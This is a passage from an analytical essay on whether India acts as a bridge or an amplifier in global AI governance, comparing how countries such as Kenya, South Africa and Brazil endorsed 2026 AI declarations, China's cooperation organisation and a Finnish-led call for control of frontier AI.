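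China can also offer more than India. Developers anywhere can download DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, and in July Xi announced 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years. *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025), an article for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, shows that there was already a China-BRICS AI centre in Shanghai. India's models are smaller, and its summit produced no promise of computing power for other countries. By arguing that poorer countries are owed access to AI, India may be helping to make the case for Chinese technology.

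The rivalry also weakens the amplifier reading. Chinese officials already argue that a small group of countries should not control access to technology, and one minister recently accused unnamed countries of disrupting AI supply chains with blacklists. A government that wants to cite another country's case against limits could cite China's. India is more useful to a democracy that doesn't want to sound like China, but few such governments seem to have needed an excuse to oppose limits so far.

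India's distance from China could still help it mediate between the United States and China. Some governments may be reluctant to choose between American and Chinese systems of rules, and India belongs to groups on both sides. The Indian Express recalls Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that any long-term slowdown in frontier AI development would need an agreement with China. India hosted Xi that same month at a forum it chaired. Neither government appears to have said that Indian diplomats raised limits on frontier AI with him.

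### How other governments chose

The table makes a rough comparison using three documents from 2026. It shows whether each country endorsed the Summit Declaration, joined the Chinese organisation as a founder, and appeared on the Call for Control's first list, published by the President of the Republic of Finland.

| Country | Summit Declaration, February | World AI Cooperation Organisation, July | Call for Control, first list, September |
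|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | No | No |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | No | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Malaysia | No | Yes | No |
| Pakistan | No | Yes | No |

None of the other eight countries made the same three choices as India. Kenya signed everything, including a text that calls for mandatory testing. Kazakhstan, which is not in the table, also joined the Chinese organisation and signed the Call. These governments evidently saw no conflict between seeking Chinese technology and supporting limits on frontier models, so a developing country can make the development claim and still support such limits.

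South Africa is the most awkward case for India because it endorsed both of the other documents but not India's. It did endorse the BRICS text that congratulated India on the summit, but probably as a courtesy to the host.

The Call's African and Asian signatories show that Finland and Norway could reach governments in the Global South without India's help. This weakens the claim that India is needed as a bridge, though India might still bring in governments that the Nordic countries could not. Brazil and Indonesia, the two largest developing democracies in the table after India, were not on the first list of signatories. India had not publicly advised any country to sign or refuse, so the decisions of Kenya and Singapore are not evidence that they ignored its advice.

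Brazil makes the development claim on its own behalf. At the Rio summit, seven months before India's AI summit, D'Auria reports that the argument was that new technologies must have a governance model that is "fair, inclusive, and equitable". India and Brazil may have reached the same view independently because both import most of their advanced technology.

### Take-up of the New Delhi initiatives

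Governments that regard India as a leader should want to use what it launched, but so far there are only modest signs of this. Most governments that endorsed the Summit Declaration did not join its Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, even though the Charter concerns the access that developing countries say they want. In September the BRICS leaders congratulated India on the summit but promised to implement Brazil's statement.

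India did get several other projects into the BRICS Declaration. Leaders welcomed a network of start-up incubators and a risk laboratory for GIFT City, a financial centre in Gujarat, according to *Brics bets on AI, startups as India pushes innovation-led growth agenda* (Abrar, 2026). They agreed only to further consider an innovation fund, which Abrar describes as still conceptual. They also "noted" a proposal for a shared store of digital public infrastructure, the identity and payment systems on which governments and companies build services.

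Digital public infrastructure is probably India's best claim to lead. India has run such systems for hundreds of millions of people and has agreements to share its experience with more than 20 countries. It has nothing comparable to offer on frontier safety, as its own safety institute is barely established. Abrar quotes executives on India's promise for the Global South, one of whom calls it a "trusted technology bridge", but they are all Indian.

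Endorsements are a poor measure of take-up. Stronger evidence would be a regulator in Nairobi testing a model with tools from the Trusted AI Commons, or a health ministry in Dhaka copying an Indian application from the Global AI Impact Commons. China's training places are also weak evidence until someone counts the people who attended.

### A clearer test of influence

Governments can use the same wording as India because they share its interests, draw on a common source or follow diplomatic habit. India's influence would be easier to see if India changed its position and a government that had held a different one then followed, with no better explanation, such as a policy change in Washington or Beijing.

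The votes on autonomous weapons come closest to testing whether other developing countries follow India, and they count against the idea. Between 2023 and 2025, India moved from opposition to support, the position most developing countries already held. But governments may listen to India more on AI policy than on weapons.

If India signed the Call for Control, the countries to watch would be Indonesia, Brazil, Egypt and Ethiopia, since all four belong to BRICS and none was among the first signatories. If two or three of them signed within a few months, that would be real evidence for the bridge reading, especially if their officials mentioned India's decision or Indian diplomats had lobbied them to sign. A signatory such as Kenya withdrawing its support after India publicly objected would be equivalent evidence for the amplifier reading. Neither test is possible while India says nothing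 about the Call.
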